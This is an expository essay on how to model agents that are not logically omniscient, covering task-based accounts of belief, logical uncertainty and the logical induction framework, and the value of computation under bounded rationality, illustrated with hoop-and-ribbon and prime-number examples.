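The remaining objection is that efficiency is defined for infinite families of ever larger questions, not for single ones. Computing perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10^60 steps, far too many for anyone, but because that number is fixed, the computation technically counts as efficient. Parikh had already made this point about single questions. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom, and its proof in that system is one line long. Aaronson answers that conclusions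 about large inputs usually, though not always, hold in practice for inputs of realistic size.

The hoop and Chip's card code, by contrast, involve easy problems. Multiplying by π is simple, and Aaronson mentions that efficient tests for primes exist, so the theory can't attribute ignorance in these cases to the difficulty of the problem. His condition about recognising the family is more useful here. The pupil has a method for finding the circumference of a circle, but when she picks up the scissors she doesn't recognise that how much ribbon to cut is a question of that kind. That describes her mistake well, but the theory would still have to explain why she doesn't recognise it.

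### What Ola lacks

Soysal adds a method to the possible-worlds picture without giving up the metalinguistic strategy. On her account, a person knows that a mathematical sentence expresses W, the one necessarily true proposition, when two conditions hold:

- she is in a state that carries this information;
- she has a method that reliably leads her to act in ways that satisfy her desires in tasks involving the sentence, within some limit R on her time, attention and energy.

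These tasks include saying whether the sentence is true and using it in a further proof. The corresponding account of belief drops the reliability requirement.

Soysal can now block the last step of the argument that Ola must know every theorem of the system she is studying. Ola still has the information that "5,801 is prime" expresses W, because information remains closed under entailment. But to know this, she also needs a method for reaching the answer. If she has none, or only one that would take months, she doesn't know it, whether or not she is fragmented.

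The result depends on R. Ola could test 5,801 by trying out divisors, and if R allows half an hour, she counts as knowing that it is prime before she has begun. This is awkward, because if someone asked her now, she would say she didn't know. One could also require the method to have already given its answer, as in Parikh's 1987 definition. Soysal prefers not to, since a person can have knowledge available without ever having used it. She suggests that the right limit may vary with context.

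She extends the account beyond mathematics by linking each proposition to a set of tasks. Believing that there is dessert in the fridge involves being able to find it, offer it to a guest or say where it is. Believing that a certain person won an election involves different abilities. Stalnaker's account can't distinguish beliefs in this way, because it gives them all the same role of disposing the person to act well in worlds where all her beliefs are true.

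The hoop example is a problem for this version. Soysal links tasks to propositions, and in flat space "the hoop is 10 cm across" and "the hoop is 10π cm round" are the same proposition. If the tasks linked to that proposition include cutting the ribbon, the woman doesn't know how wide her hoop is. If they don't, she knows how far round it is, even though she can't cut the ribbon. Allowing worlds with curved space would separate the two propositions, so each could have its own tasks. That repair doesn't work for Chip, whose code is 107 in exactly the worlds where it is the 28th prime.

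Soysal's account also has an unwelcome consequence for conjunctions. Suppose Ola knows the basics of arithmetic, which entail some theorem. The basics are true in the same worlds as the conjunction of the basics and the theorem, so she knows that conjunction, yet she doesn't know the theorem. Soysal thus takes one of the three ways out of Hoek's puzzle about closure, which is to deny that whoever believes a conjunction believes each conjunct. She makes this easier to accept by distinguishing the proposition from the way we report it. "Ola knows the basics and the theorem" suggests that Ola can do both kinds of task, so we can deny that report even though she knows the proposition.

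### Choosing well in normal circumstances

Kipper and colleagues avoid both difficulties by linking the tasks to sentences. Each sentence has its normal circumstances, in which someone who believes it should be able to act on it. In those circumstances the agent faces decisions, each with a set of options and a time limit. Her decision procedure picks an option, and if it doesn't finish in time, she does nothing. The definition is then:

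An agent believes φ if and only if, in all circumstances normal for φ, her procedure never picks an option that another option dominates given φ.

Dominance is a little easier to achieve here than in Hoek's principle, because one option only has to be at least as good as the other in every relevant world and better in some. Doing nothing also has to count as an option. Otherwise, someone too slow to ever answer a question would never pick a bad option, and so would count as believing everything.

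"Given φ" also needs clarifying, because φ alone may not settle what Chip should do. When the bank teller asks for his code, he should say "107". But in some worlds where his code is 107, the teller is a thief and Chip would do better to make up a number. Kipper and colleagues let the context add information to φ, for instance that the teller is honest. If φ is impossible, like "7 × 8 = 54", they suggest that the information might be that the sentence is true, as in the metalinguistic strategy.

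Chip can believe that his code is on his list of the three-digit primes without believing that it is a three-digit prime. Acting on the first belief normally means saying "Yes" when someone asks whether the code is on the list, and he can do that by looking for 107. To have the second belief, he must be able to say "Yes" when someone asks whether the code is a three-digit prime, and he may have no method for that, or only one that is too slow. A person can fail to believe that 107 is prime for the same reason.

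The case of the woman with the hoop is no longer a problem either. Telling people the width and picking out a box belong to one belief, and cutting ribbon belongs to another. If she reliably cuts the ribbon at 20 cm and gives that length when asked, she believes that the hoop is 20 cm around. She also believes that it is 10 cm across, and holding both beliefs doesn't commit her to anything else.

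A theory that so easily allows people to believe something without believing its consequences must explain why they usually believe both. Kipper and colleagues point to procedures that can answer more than one question, like the usual test for divisibility by 6, which checks that the last digit is even and that the digits add up to a multiple of 3. The first check is the test for divisibility by 2, so anyone who uses this procedure on 294 can also tell whether it is divisible by 2, and in less time. Looking the number up among memorised multiples of 6 answers only the question about 6. The theory thus predicts which consequences a person will see based on how she reaches her answers. It also explains why some inferences are harder than others, since the harder ones take longer or need a method that she doesn't have.

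### Who decides what is normal?

Suppose Chip tells the teller his code, and the teller asks whether it is prime. Given that the code is 107, "Yes" is a better answer than "No" or silence, but Chip says nothing in the time he has. If this conversation is among the normal circumstances for "my code is 107", he doesn't believe that his code is 107, even though he has just told the teller the code.

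Kipper and colleagues can exclude the conversation, because they allow the circumstances for a belief to depend on the task. They compare normal circumstances to the oxygen a match needs to light. But we can find out by experiment what a match needs, whereas we exclude the question about primes because we already think that someone can know his code without being able to answer that question. Chip's procedure explains why he is silent, but we decide that his silence counts against one belief and not the other, and the definition does not explain why it does.

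Soysal suggests using what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls a dispositional stereotype, the set of dispositions that people ordinarily associate with a belief. This gives the theorist something to study besides her own intuitions. But what Chip believes would then depend partly on what other people expect of believers. Bio and Khemlani's scavenger-hunt experiments suggest that these expectations can be too generous.

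Time limits vary too. Parikh notes that a chess champion may see 20 moves ahead in an endgame but usually can't in the middle of a game, and that what a person finds easy depends on her mood and energy. In another example, a woman tells her husband that she has a doctor's appointment at 2:30, and later wonders whether he has realised that she can't collect their daughter at 3. The inference is short, but whether we credit him with it depends on what we know of his habits. Parikh concludes that a formal theory shouldn't try to fix what counts as easy. A theory that leaves the limit open still allows comparisons, for example that the person with the usual test for 6 will answer the question about 2 sooner than the question about 6. But we can't use it to determine whether the husband believes that his wife will be busy at 3 until we have decided how long to give him.

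### Is a memorised answer a belief?

None of these definitions requires a person to calculate. In another of Soysal's examples, Ola is good at mental arithmetic, while Pars has memorised some multiplications, including 197 × 49 = 9,653. If Pars's source was reliable, they both know this product. This seems right, since few adults work out 7 × 8 each time. The haberdasher with a chart in her head likewise has a belief about each size of hoop on it. Ola and Pars differ when given a new multiplication, because only Ola has an answer.

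Aaronson discusses a table that contains every possible conversation up to some enormous length, with suitable replies. The table would be finite, but far too large for the observable universe. Some philosophers hold that it would understand nothing, while a compact program that gave the same replies would need to represent concepts and reason with them. Aaronson is reluctant to take sides. Under the definitions above, the table would seem to provide beliefs as long as looking up an entry was fast enough. Someone who finds this absurd must add a condition on how the procedure works inside. That would be a real change to theories otherwise based only on what a procedure achieves and how quickly, and the condition would have to allow for Pars.

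### What the pupil should have worked out

These theories describe what people believe, and say little about what they ought to believe. Kipper and colleagues suggest that a logically competent agent might be one whose procedures respect words like "and", so that they return "true" for a conjunction exactly when they do for both halves. For a more ideal kind of rationality, one could require her to avoid dominated options in all circumstances, but nobody who needs time to think could do that. The pupil may well meet the weaker standard. She understands "and", she knows the formula and she could multiply by π in a few seconds, yet she cuts at twice the width. Most people would say that she should have used the formula, and neither standard explains why. (Whether a calculation is worth the time it takes is a question about choice, which needs a theory of its own.)

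The accounts also deal mainly with all-or-nothing belief, and Kipper and colleagues leave credences for future work. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, move towards them by allowing procedures that make random choices and sometimes give wrong answers. They treat a "Yes" from such a procedure as evidence. Some fast tests for primes work this way. A prime always passes, while a composite number passes any one round at most a quarter of the time, so it has less than one chance in a million of passing ten. Someone whose number has passed ten rounds therefore has excellent evidence that it is prime. But the woman with the scissors may want to estimate how likely her ribbon is to reach even though her procedure has so far returned only "?".

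## How can unproved mathematics be given probabilities?

Someone whose method has so far returned only "?" may still need a probability. Suppose she has to bet on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, without time to compute it. A credence of 0.1 seems sensible, and 0.99 does not. Her uncertainty is logical uncertainty, since the digit follows from things she already accepts and she could work it out with enough thought. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with uncertainty about a coin tossed out of sight, which she can't resolve by thinking alone.

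The consequences of measurements can be logically uncertain, as can purely mathematical truths. If a hoop is exactly one metre across, the 87,653rd decimal place of its circumference in metres is 7 exactly when the same decimal place of π is 7. Someone who knows the hoop's exact diameter and the formula for circumference could still have no better credence than 0.1 that the digit is 7.

This affects ordinary prediction, because people can test a hypothesis against evidence only if they know what it implies. Suppose a machine shows either the 87,653rd digit of π or a digit picked at random, and an agent gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. The machine displays a 7. If the digit of π is a 7, her credence that the machine is showing π should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. If it is any other digit, her credence should fall to 0. But she doesn't know the digit. If she gives it a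 0.1 chance of being a 7, the display is equally likely on both hypotheses, and her credence stays at 0.5 until she does some mathematics. The classical model avoids the problem by assuming that she knows the digit.

The accounts of Pettigrew and of Skipper and Bjerring both let her doubt the digit, but until she has done enough of the calculation, they allow a credence of 0.99 as readily as one of 0.1. A stricter requirement is that, if she has no better information, her credence should match how often similar statements are true. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this requirement to the statistician Leonard Savage, writing in 1967.

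### Why one fixed set of probabilities fails

The simplest plan would be a computer program that assigns a fixed probability to every sentence of arithmetic. It would give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and 0 to every sentence the axioms refute. If the axioms imply that two sentences can't both be true, the probability it gives to "one or the other" would be the sum of their probabilities. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute could have any probabilities that fit these rules.

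Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no such program exists. Suppose there were one, and it could compute each probability as precisely as we liked. We could then do the following:

1. Put all the sentences of arithmetic in a list and take the first, S. The probabilities of S and "not S" add up to 1, so at least one of them is above 0. Compute both more and more precisely until one is clearly above 0, and accept that sentence.
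2. Take the next sentence, T. Compute the probability that T is true together with what we have accepted, and the probability that "not T" is. These add up to the probability of what we have accepted, which is above 0, so at least one of them is above 0 too. Accept T or "not T" accordingly.
3. Go on like this through the whole list. What we accept never contradicts the axioms, because any combination that did would have probability 0.
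4. We would then have a mechanical method that accepts or rejects every sentence of arithmetic without ever contradicting the axioms. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that there is no such method.

So no program with coherent probabilities can be explicitly omniscient, even about theorems alone. A theorem of Alfred Tarski's implies that the probabilities needed for omniscience about all arithmetical truths, provable or not, can't even be defined by a formula of arithmetic.

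A program can still approach probabilities of the first kind by revising its answers. It goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences already accepted. There is no general test for such contradictions, but the program can accept a sentence provisionally and go back if a contradiction turns up. Its decision on each sentence eventually stops changing. A weighted average of several such sets of decisions gives probabilities between 0 and 1. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless in practice, because nobody can tell at any stage how far the current figure is from the final one.

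Several earlier proposals ran into these obstacles. In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman stated conditions for coherent probabilities over sentences. He also wanted confidence in a general statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, to approach 1 as one checks more of its instances. Mercier and colleagues show that a condition of this kind makes the probabilities of arithmetical sentences coincide with their truth, which no program can compute even by revising its answers. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition on general statements, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program can approximate them. Demski had proposed probabilities in 2012 that a program can approximate and that are coherent in the limit, so they can't satisfy that condition. Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal, like Hacking's, relaxes the rule about entailment until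 someone has proved the entailment.

Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement on its own. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it allows a reasoner to be certain that a program will output 0 and also certain that it will output 1, until the program finishes. Relaxing the rule about entailment also leaves open what to believe before then.

### Shares in theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues require probabilities to be sensible during the reasoning as well as in the limit. They call their approach logical induction and describe it as a stock market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. Every day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each share, which represents her credence in the sentence, and she must buy or sell shares at that price.

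In the constructed version, the reasoner writes out prices for finitely many sentences each day, and every other sentence has price 0. This separates what she already believes from what she could work out.

Meanwhile, a slow process lists theorems. By day *n*, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner can see this list, but she aims to do better than wait for theorems to appear on it.

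Traders try to make money from her prices. A trader is a rule that takes the day's number and the price history and determines how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The rule must be efficient in Aaronson's sense, with the day's number in place of the length of the input. His arguments partly inspired this restriction. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price never makes a trader switch abruptly from buying to selling.

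Many shares never pay out, because the axioms prove neither the sentence nor its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings on day *n* using every plausible world for that day. A plausible world is a way of labelling sentences true or false that handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes every theorem listed so far true. Many of these are impossible worlds. Early on, for example, 107 isn't prime in some of them.

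A trader exploits the market if the value of his cash and shares, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. He can then gain without end while risking only a bounded loss. This gives the criterion:

A market is a logical inductor if and only if no efficient trader exploits it.

Under the betting argument for full omniscience, a reasoner is irrational if a bookmaker could cheat her even once, and the bookmaker may know any theorem. Under the new criterion, she is irrational only if someone with limited computing power could keep taking her money forever. A bookmaker who happens to know the 87,653rd digit of π can therefore take money from her without showing that she is irrational.

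### One trade, before and after the proof

Suppose the axioms include some facts about a hoop: it is a perfect circle in flat space, and it is a whole number of centimetres across. It is then at most 10 cm across exactly when a 32 cm ribbon reaches round it, but the process hasn't yet listed this as a theorem. The reasoner's price is $0.50 for "the hoop is at most 10 cm across" and $0.80 for "the ribbon reaches". A trader buys one share of the first and sells one share of the second, which brings in $0.30. His overall result depends on which sentences are true:

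| Plausible world | His share is worth | He owes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences true | $1 | $1 | +$0.30 |
| Both sentences false | $0 | $0 | +$0.30 |
| Only the first true | $1 | $0 | +$1.30 |
| Only the second true | $0 | $1 | −$0.70 |

Before the equivalence is on the list, all four worlds are plausible, and he may lose $0.70. Once it is on the list, only the first two remain plausible, and he is $0.30 ahead in both, so the gain counts even if nobody measures the hoop.

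If the reasoner left her prices unchanged after the proof, the trader could repeat the trade every day and gain $0.30 each time with no risk. That would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor the price gap can't last. If a trader instead repeated the trade every day for two sentences he only guessed to be equivalent, and no proof ever appeared, his possible losses would grow by $0.70 a day, so he wouldn't count as exploiting the market however much he stood to gain.

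### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that produces one. They start with a single trader and look for prices at which he can't profit. Suppose he orders 0.6 − *p* shares of a certain sentence when its price is *p*, selling if the number is negative. The algorithm adds the size of his order to the price, keeping the result between 0 and 1. Here the adjusted price is *p* + 0.6 − *p* = 0.6, and at that price he neither buys nor sells. If he bought one share regardless of price, the adjustment would push the price up to 1, where a share can't make a profit.

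Orders for one sentence can also depend on the prices of others. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so he can't gain in any world.

The guarantee requires orders that vary continuously with price, as the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents" shows. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is false and everyone should sell. A trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. If his orders must be continuous, he neither buys nor sells at some price near 50 cents.

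The algorithm can't always find the exact fixed point, so it searches through lists of prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most $1/2^*n* on day *n*. His total gain is then less than $1.

The market must prevent exploitation by every efficient trader, and there are infinitely many of them. The algorithm therefore combines them into one trading firm, adding more of them each day and keeping each within a budget. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. But the algorithm sets prices that keep the firm's total gain below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

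### Theorems ahead of their proofs

Many results follow from the criterion alone, and most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the result were false. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving from below $0.40 to above $0.60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least $0.20 each time.

The prices are also coherent in the limit. They approach 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and if two sentences are incompatible, the final price of "A or B" is the sum of the final prices of A and B. The result of Mercier and colleagues implies that no program can compute these final prices. The algorithm is consistent with that result because it only computes each day's prices, which don't have to be coherent. On a given day, even a sentence and its double negation can have different prices. Garber's agent,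 by contrast, never makes mistakes about "and", "or" and "not".

So "107 is prime" and "5,801 is prime" will both have prices close to 1 eventually, and "7 × 8 = 54" will have one close to 0. A reasoner who gave every sentence probability 0 until she saw a proof of it, and probability 1 afterwards, would achieve as much for theorems. What distinguishes logical inductors is that they can anticipate proofs. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that one can write down efficiently, even if they are hard to prove, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be the price of the *n*th on day *n*. Then:

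Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as *n* grows.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't imply that it does so for every input. The only way to prove it for input *n* is to run the program on *n*, which might take until day 2^*n*. But the sentence "on input *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, so for large enough *n* its price is close to $1 by day *n*, long before the run ends. Otherwise, a trader could buy one of these shares whenever the price was below $0.90, wait for the run to end, collect at least $0.10 profit, and start again with a later sentence. His profits would grow without limit, though he would never have more than one share at risk.

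Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy judging the results of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced them without rigorous proofs. After Hardy has verified enough of these results, he has good reason to trust the next one before he can prove it.

Where no such pattern exists, the prices match frequencies. The paper's example uses the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that writing out even the fourth position in ordinary digits would be hopeless. Ordinary positions wouldn't work, because a computer can find the *n*th digit of π in reasonable time even for large *n*. If no efficient method can pick out places where a 7 is more or less likely than usual, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1. It stays near 0.1 until there is time to work out the digit, and then goes to 0 or 1. The criterion therefore requires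 the credence of 0.1 that seemed sensible at the start.

Logical inductors are also well calibrated, in a limited sense. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced at about 0.8 when their turn comes converges, it converges to about 80%. But it may never converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block are true if a certain distant digit is even and false if it is odd. A price of 0.5 for each sentence is the best anyone can do, yet after a block of a billion true sentences those prices will look far too low.

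Even in the limit, explicit omniscience extends only to theorems. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, its probability will never approach 1, however many even numbers one checks, so Gaifman does not get what he wanted. This is less of a loss than it seems, as we can see from a program that never stops but that the axioms can't prove never stops. The probability of "it stops at some point" stays above 0, but the probability of "it stops within a million steps", or within any other number of steps one can compute, approaches 0.

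### Diameters and circumferences

Prices on linked claims can come into line even when neither claim has a proof. Suppose there is an endless row of hoops like the one in the trade, and for each there is the sentence that it is at most 10 cm across and the sentence that a 32 cm ribbon reaches round it. Suppose also that the process is so slow that it lists the equivalence for the *n*th hoop only on day 2^*n*. For the 20th hoop, that is after more than a million days. If Aₙ and Bₙ are the two sentences about the *n*th hoop, then nevertheless:

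Pₙ(Aₙ) − Pₙ(Bₙ) → 0 as *n* grows.

This is because a trader who finds a gap of $0.30 can buy the cheaper share, sell the more expensive one, and wait for the proof before looking for the next hoop with a similar gap. He never risks more than $0.70 on an open trade, and if such gaps kept appearing, he would keep gaining $0.30. He may have to wait a very long time between trades, but the criterion sets no time limit on his gains.

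The result also covers relations other than equivalence. If each sentence in one series entails its partner in another, its price will eventually exceed its partner's by at most an error that shrinks to zero. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, exactly three of every seven sentences are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The seven prices will add up to about 3 long before anyone can say which ones should be 1. Similarly, for the hoop that is exactly a metre across, the prices of the ten possible digits in a distant decimal place of its circumference will add up to about 1, and each will be about 0.1 if the digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem.

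Pricing a hoop's two sentences equally is different from getting theorems right. The two prices can agree and both be badly wrong about the hoop. If the reasoner prices both sentences at 0.6, she still can't work out by mathematics alone whether the ribbon reaches. Conversely, on any given day, she may price "107 is prime" near 1 and still price some hoop's two sentences differently. The criterion makes both kinds of error die out over time, though not necessarily together.

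### How a measurement gets in

The list of theorems comes from axioms, so it does not include physical measurements. To use a measurement of a hoop, someone has to express it as a sentence. She can introduce a new symbol for the hoop's diameter, add axioms that make the hoop a circle in flat space, and then condition her prices on "the diameter is 10 cm", just as a Bayesian would. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that conditioning every day's prices on the same sentence produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms, so all the guarantees still hold after a measurement.

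Conditional prices may be poor on any particular day. Suppose the woman with the scissors has a price of 0.5 for "the diameter is 10 cm" and 0.35 for "the diameter is 10 cm and the 32 cm ribbon reaches". Conditional on the measurement, her credence that the ribbon reaches is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7, which represents her ignorance. It should be 1, and in the long run it will approach 1. The usual formula can even give a probability above 1. If a conjunction has price 0.12 and one of its halves has price 0.01, the formula gives 1,200%, so the definition caps the result at 1.

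The method also handles repeated observations if the language has a series of new symbols, each standing for the result of one yes-or-no observation. The limiting probability of any finite run of results is then at least some fixed fraction of the probability given by the universal semimeasure, Ray Solomonoff's idealised predictor, which gives more weight to sequences that short computer programs can generate. The limiting probabilities can therefore support ordinary scientific induction about observations as well as predictions about theorems, but no one can calculate them exactly.

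An endless stream of truly random results, unlike a single measured hoop, raises a problem because the basic theory requires that a program could generate everything on the list. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one can build a logical inductor that receives one random bit a day, but they leave the construction out of the paper.

### Guarantees without dates

These guarantees all concern the long run. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices on day 23 are set to 0, or its prices on the first million days are changed arbitrarily. This is because a trader can make only a finite profit from a finite number of bad days, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

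Suppose the pupil who cuts ribbon at twice the width of the hoop did this for one hoop after another for ever, and each time priced a share in "twice the width will reach" at $0.90. A trader could sell her that share every time and keep the money. If she never changed her prices, she wouldn't be a logical inductor, so the theory rules out a systematic error that lasts for ever, but it doesn't rule out the same error on the first hoop, or on the first thousand. It also doesn't imply anything about what she should think today about one hard inference. The sentence about that inference belongs to many series, as any question belongs to many of Aaronson's families, and for each series the guarantee begins at some unknown later point.

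The known algorithm is also too slow to be practical. It finds each day's prices by trying one list after another, and the proofs give only weak bounds on how long the prices take to become accurate. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge these drawbacks in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They add that it is unclear whether logical inductors make good use of old evidence, the problem Garber addressed, or assign sensible probabilities to what would follow if a theorem were false.

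Garrabrant and colleagues note that allowing traders less computing time would give faster logical inductors that recognise fewer patterns. These inductors would still rely on the long run, so Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit-computable probabilities applies to them too. A guarantee about the limit gives little reason to trust today's figure without a known rate of improvement. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only as the amount of data grows without end, but they know roughly how fast their estimates improve. Logical inductors do somewhat better than the program that keeps revising its verdicts, because their prices on day *n* already reflect patterns whose proofs come much later, although nobody can say from which day this holds.

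Work from 2026 treats the general problem as open. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements one has neither proved nor disproved. Mercier and colleagues, who don't discuss logical induction, are still looking for computable probabilities that take account of logical relations without requiring omniscience. They suggest requiring only that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B should be certain of B. That would let the woman with the scissors be unsure about her ribbon until she learns how a circle's width and circumference are related, but it wouldn't determine how unsure she should be.

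Logical induction answers that question in the long run, but it doesn't determine which calculation she should do first. The algorithm sets prices for whatever sentences its traders trade in, and it has no way of concentrating on the one sentence that matters to someone about to cut a ribbon.

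## How should an agent choose when working things out costs effort?

Calculating takes effort and may bring gains, so whether to calculate, and what to calculate, is a choice like any other. For a classical agent, such as an ideal Bayesian, the gain is always zero, because learning a mathematical truth changes none of her credences and so can't change her choice. In 1913, Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. The course text *Bounded Rationality* points out that two ideal Bayesians who cared only about winning would end the game before the first move, either by agreeing to a draw or by one of them resigning.

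### What a calculation is worth

Suppose a real woman needs a metal strip to go round a hoop 70 cm across. A shop sells a 210 cm strip for 5 and a 225 cm strip for 6. If she buys the short one and it doesn't reach, she has to buy the long one as well. In flat space the hoop is 70π cm round, about 219.9 cm, so the short strip is too short. She hasn't worked this out, and her credence that the short strip is enough is 0.5. She can do one of three things:

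- Buy the short strip. She expects to pay 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 11 = 8.
- Buy the long strip. She pays 6.
- Calculate first, then buy the cheaper strip that reaches. She expects to pay 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5, plus whatever the calculation costs her.

Without the calculation she would buy the long strip, so the calculation is worth 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 to her. She should do it if the time and trouble cost her less than that. Other credences give other values:

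| Credence that 210 cm is enough | Best purchase without calculating | Expected price | Expected price after calculating | Value of calculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Long | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Long | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | Long | 6 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | Short | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Short | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The top row describes the classical agent. She believes that the hoop is 70 cm across and therefore that 210 cm won't reach, so no calculation can change what she buys. The bottom row describes the pupil who thinks that twice the width goes round any hoop. She is certain that 210 cm is more than enough, so she buys the short strip and pays 11 in the end. A calculation would have saved her 5, but by her own credences it was worth nothing, so the rule can't help her or anyone else who starts without doubt.

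The last column gives expected savings, which can differ a lot from actual ones. A woman with credence 0.5 would have bought the long strip anyway, so calculating saves her nothing. With credence 0.9 she would have bought the short one, and calculating saves her 5. In both cases she should be willing to pay up to 0.5, because she can't tell what the calculation will save her without already knowing the answer.

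### Counting the cost of thinking

This comparison rests on Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The philosopher Gregory Wheeler describes the theorem as a piece of Bayesian lore with roots in remarks by Ramsey. According to the lore, any apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning, which one should weigh against the quality of the choice. Good distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the effort of thinking, from type II rationality, which includes it. He also wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, such as the woman's 0.5, which change through thinking, without new evidence.

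The economist Herbert Simon argued from the 1950s on that a theory of choice should take account of the chooser's limits. His best-known proposal is satisficing, which Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates with a hotel booking. Someone decides that her room must cost less than $150, be within five miles of a conference, have at least three stars and include breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all these conditions. She may miss a much better room six miles away, but she avoids a long search. In the 1970s Simon drew a more general distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns whether someone chose the right thing, and procedural rationality, which concerns whether she used a good procedure for choosing, given her abilities.

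In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computations as actions whose value depends on how much they improve the final choice. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of the book, lists two cases where computing is pointless: when the time spent outweighs the gain, and when the result can't change the choice. In the strip example, the first case occurs when the calculation costs more than 0.5, and the second occurs in the top and bottom rows of the table. Liu also notes the assumption that the agent knows the outcome of each action but not how good that outcome is. This fits the example well, since the woman knows that she will come home with a 210 cm strip but not whether it will be any use.

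She also has to decide how exact to be. She doesn't need many digits of π, because 70 × 3.1 is 217, which already rules out the short strip. In *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz describes Protos, a program he built that controls how precisely it infers probabilities and uses information about its progress to decide when to stop computing and act.

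### Deciding whether to decide

Checking whether 210 cm is enough takes one multiplication, but finding out whether that multiplication was worth doing took four multiplications, two additions and a subtraction. If thinking takes effort, the woman should have asked whether it was worth working out the value of the calculation, and answering that would have taken effort too.

Thorstad describes the regress as a series of decision problems. In D₀ the woman chooses which strip to buy. D₁ adds ways of making that choice, such as calculating or guessing. D₂ adds ways of choosing among those methods, and so on without end. Each problem seems to improve on the one before for the same reason, so it is unclear which one she faces.

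Engineers can benefit from some metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to solve a problem. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide resources between metareasoning and solving the problem itself. Horvitz's work with Protos also found that spending some effort on reasoning about the best way to tackle a decision can be worthwhile. This supports adding one level of reasoning, but it gives no general rule for when to stop adding levels.

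Some economists have tried to follow the series to its end. Barton Lipman extended it beyond every finite level, to a point where adding levels changes nothing, and took the best option there. Philippe Mongin looked for an action that every sufficiently high level leads to. Thorstad doubts that these problems matter much to people of limited ability, because the effort needed to solve each level rises quickly and the benefit soon shrinks. He also reports Mongin's finding that a solution exists only if deliberation ends in the same action whatever the world is like, which makes it useless for responding to evidence.

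Both approaches need a principle that connects the top of the series to the purchase in the shop. The principle comes from Simon, who wrote in 1976 that "Behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation." By this principle, if it was reasonable to guess, it was also reasonable to buy whichever strip the guess favoured.

Thorstad's main objection uses the puzzle about the bat and the ball that together cost $1.10. He cites evidence that people who answer "10 cents" are aware that they might be wrong. They take longer over the puzzle, and feel less sure of their answer, than with similar puzzles that contain no trap. When the numbers are different, they tend not to make the mistake. A person who never trusted a quick answer would waste a great deal of effort, so someone who manages their thinking sensibly will sometimes accept a wrong one. It may therefore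 have been reasonable not to check. But "10 cents" is still a bad answer reached by bad reasoning, and people withdraw it when someone explains the mistake, whereas Simon's principle implies that they have nothing to withdraw.

The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that at some level one should stop deliberating and do something good enough. Thorstad agrees that one should stop, but a solution has to justify stopping, and even a satisficer can deliberate about which conditions an option must meet to be good enough.

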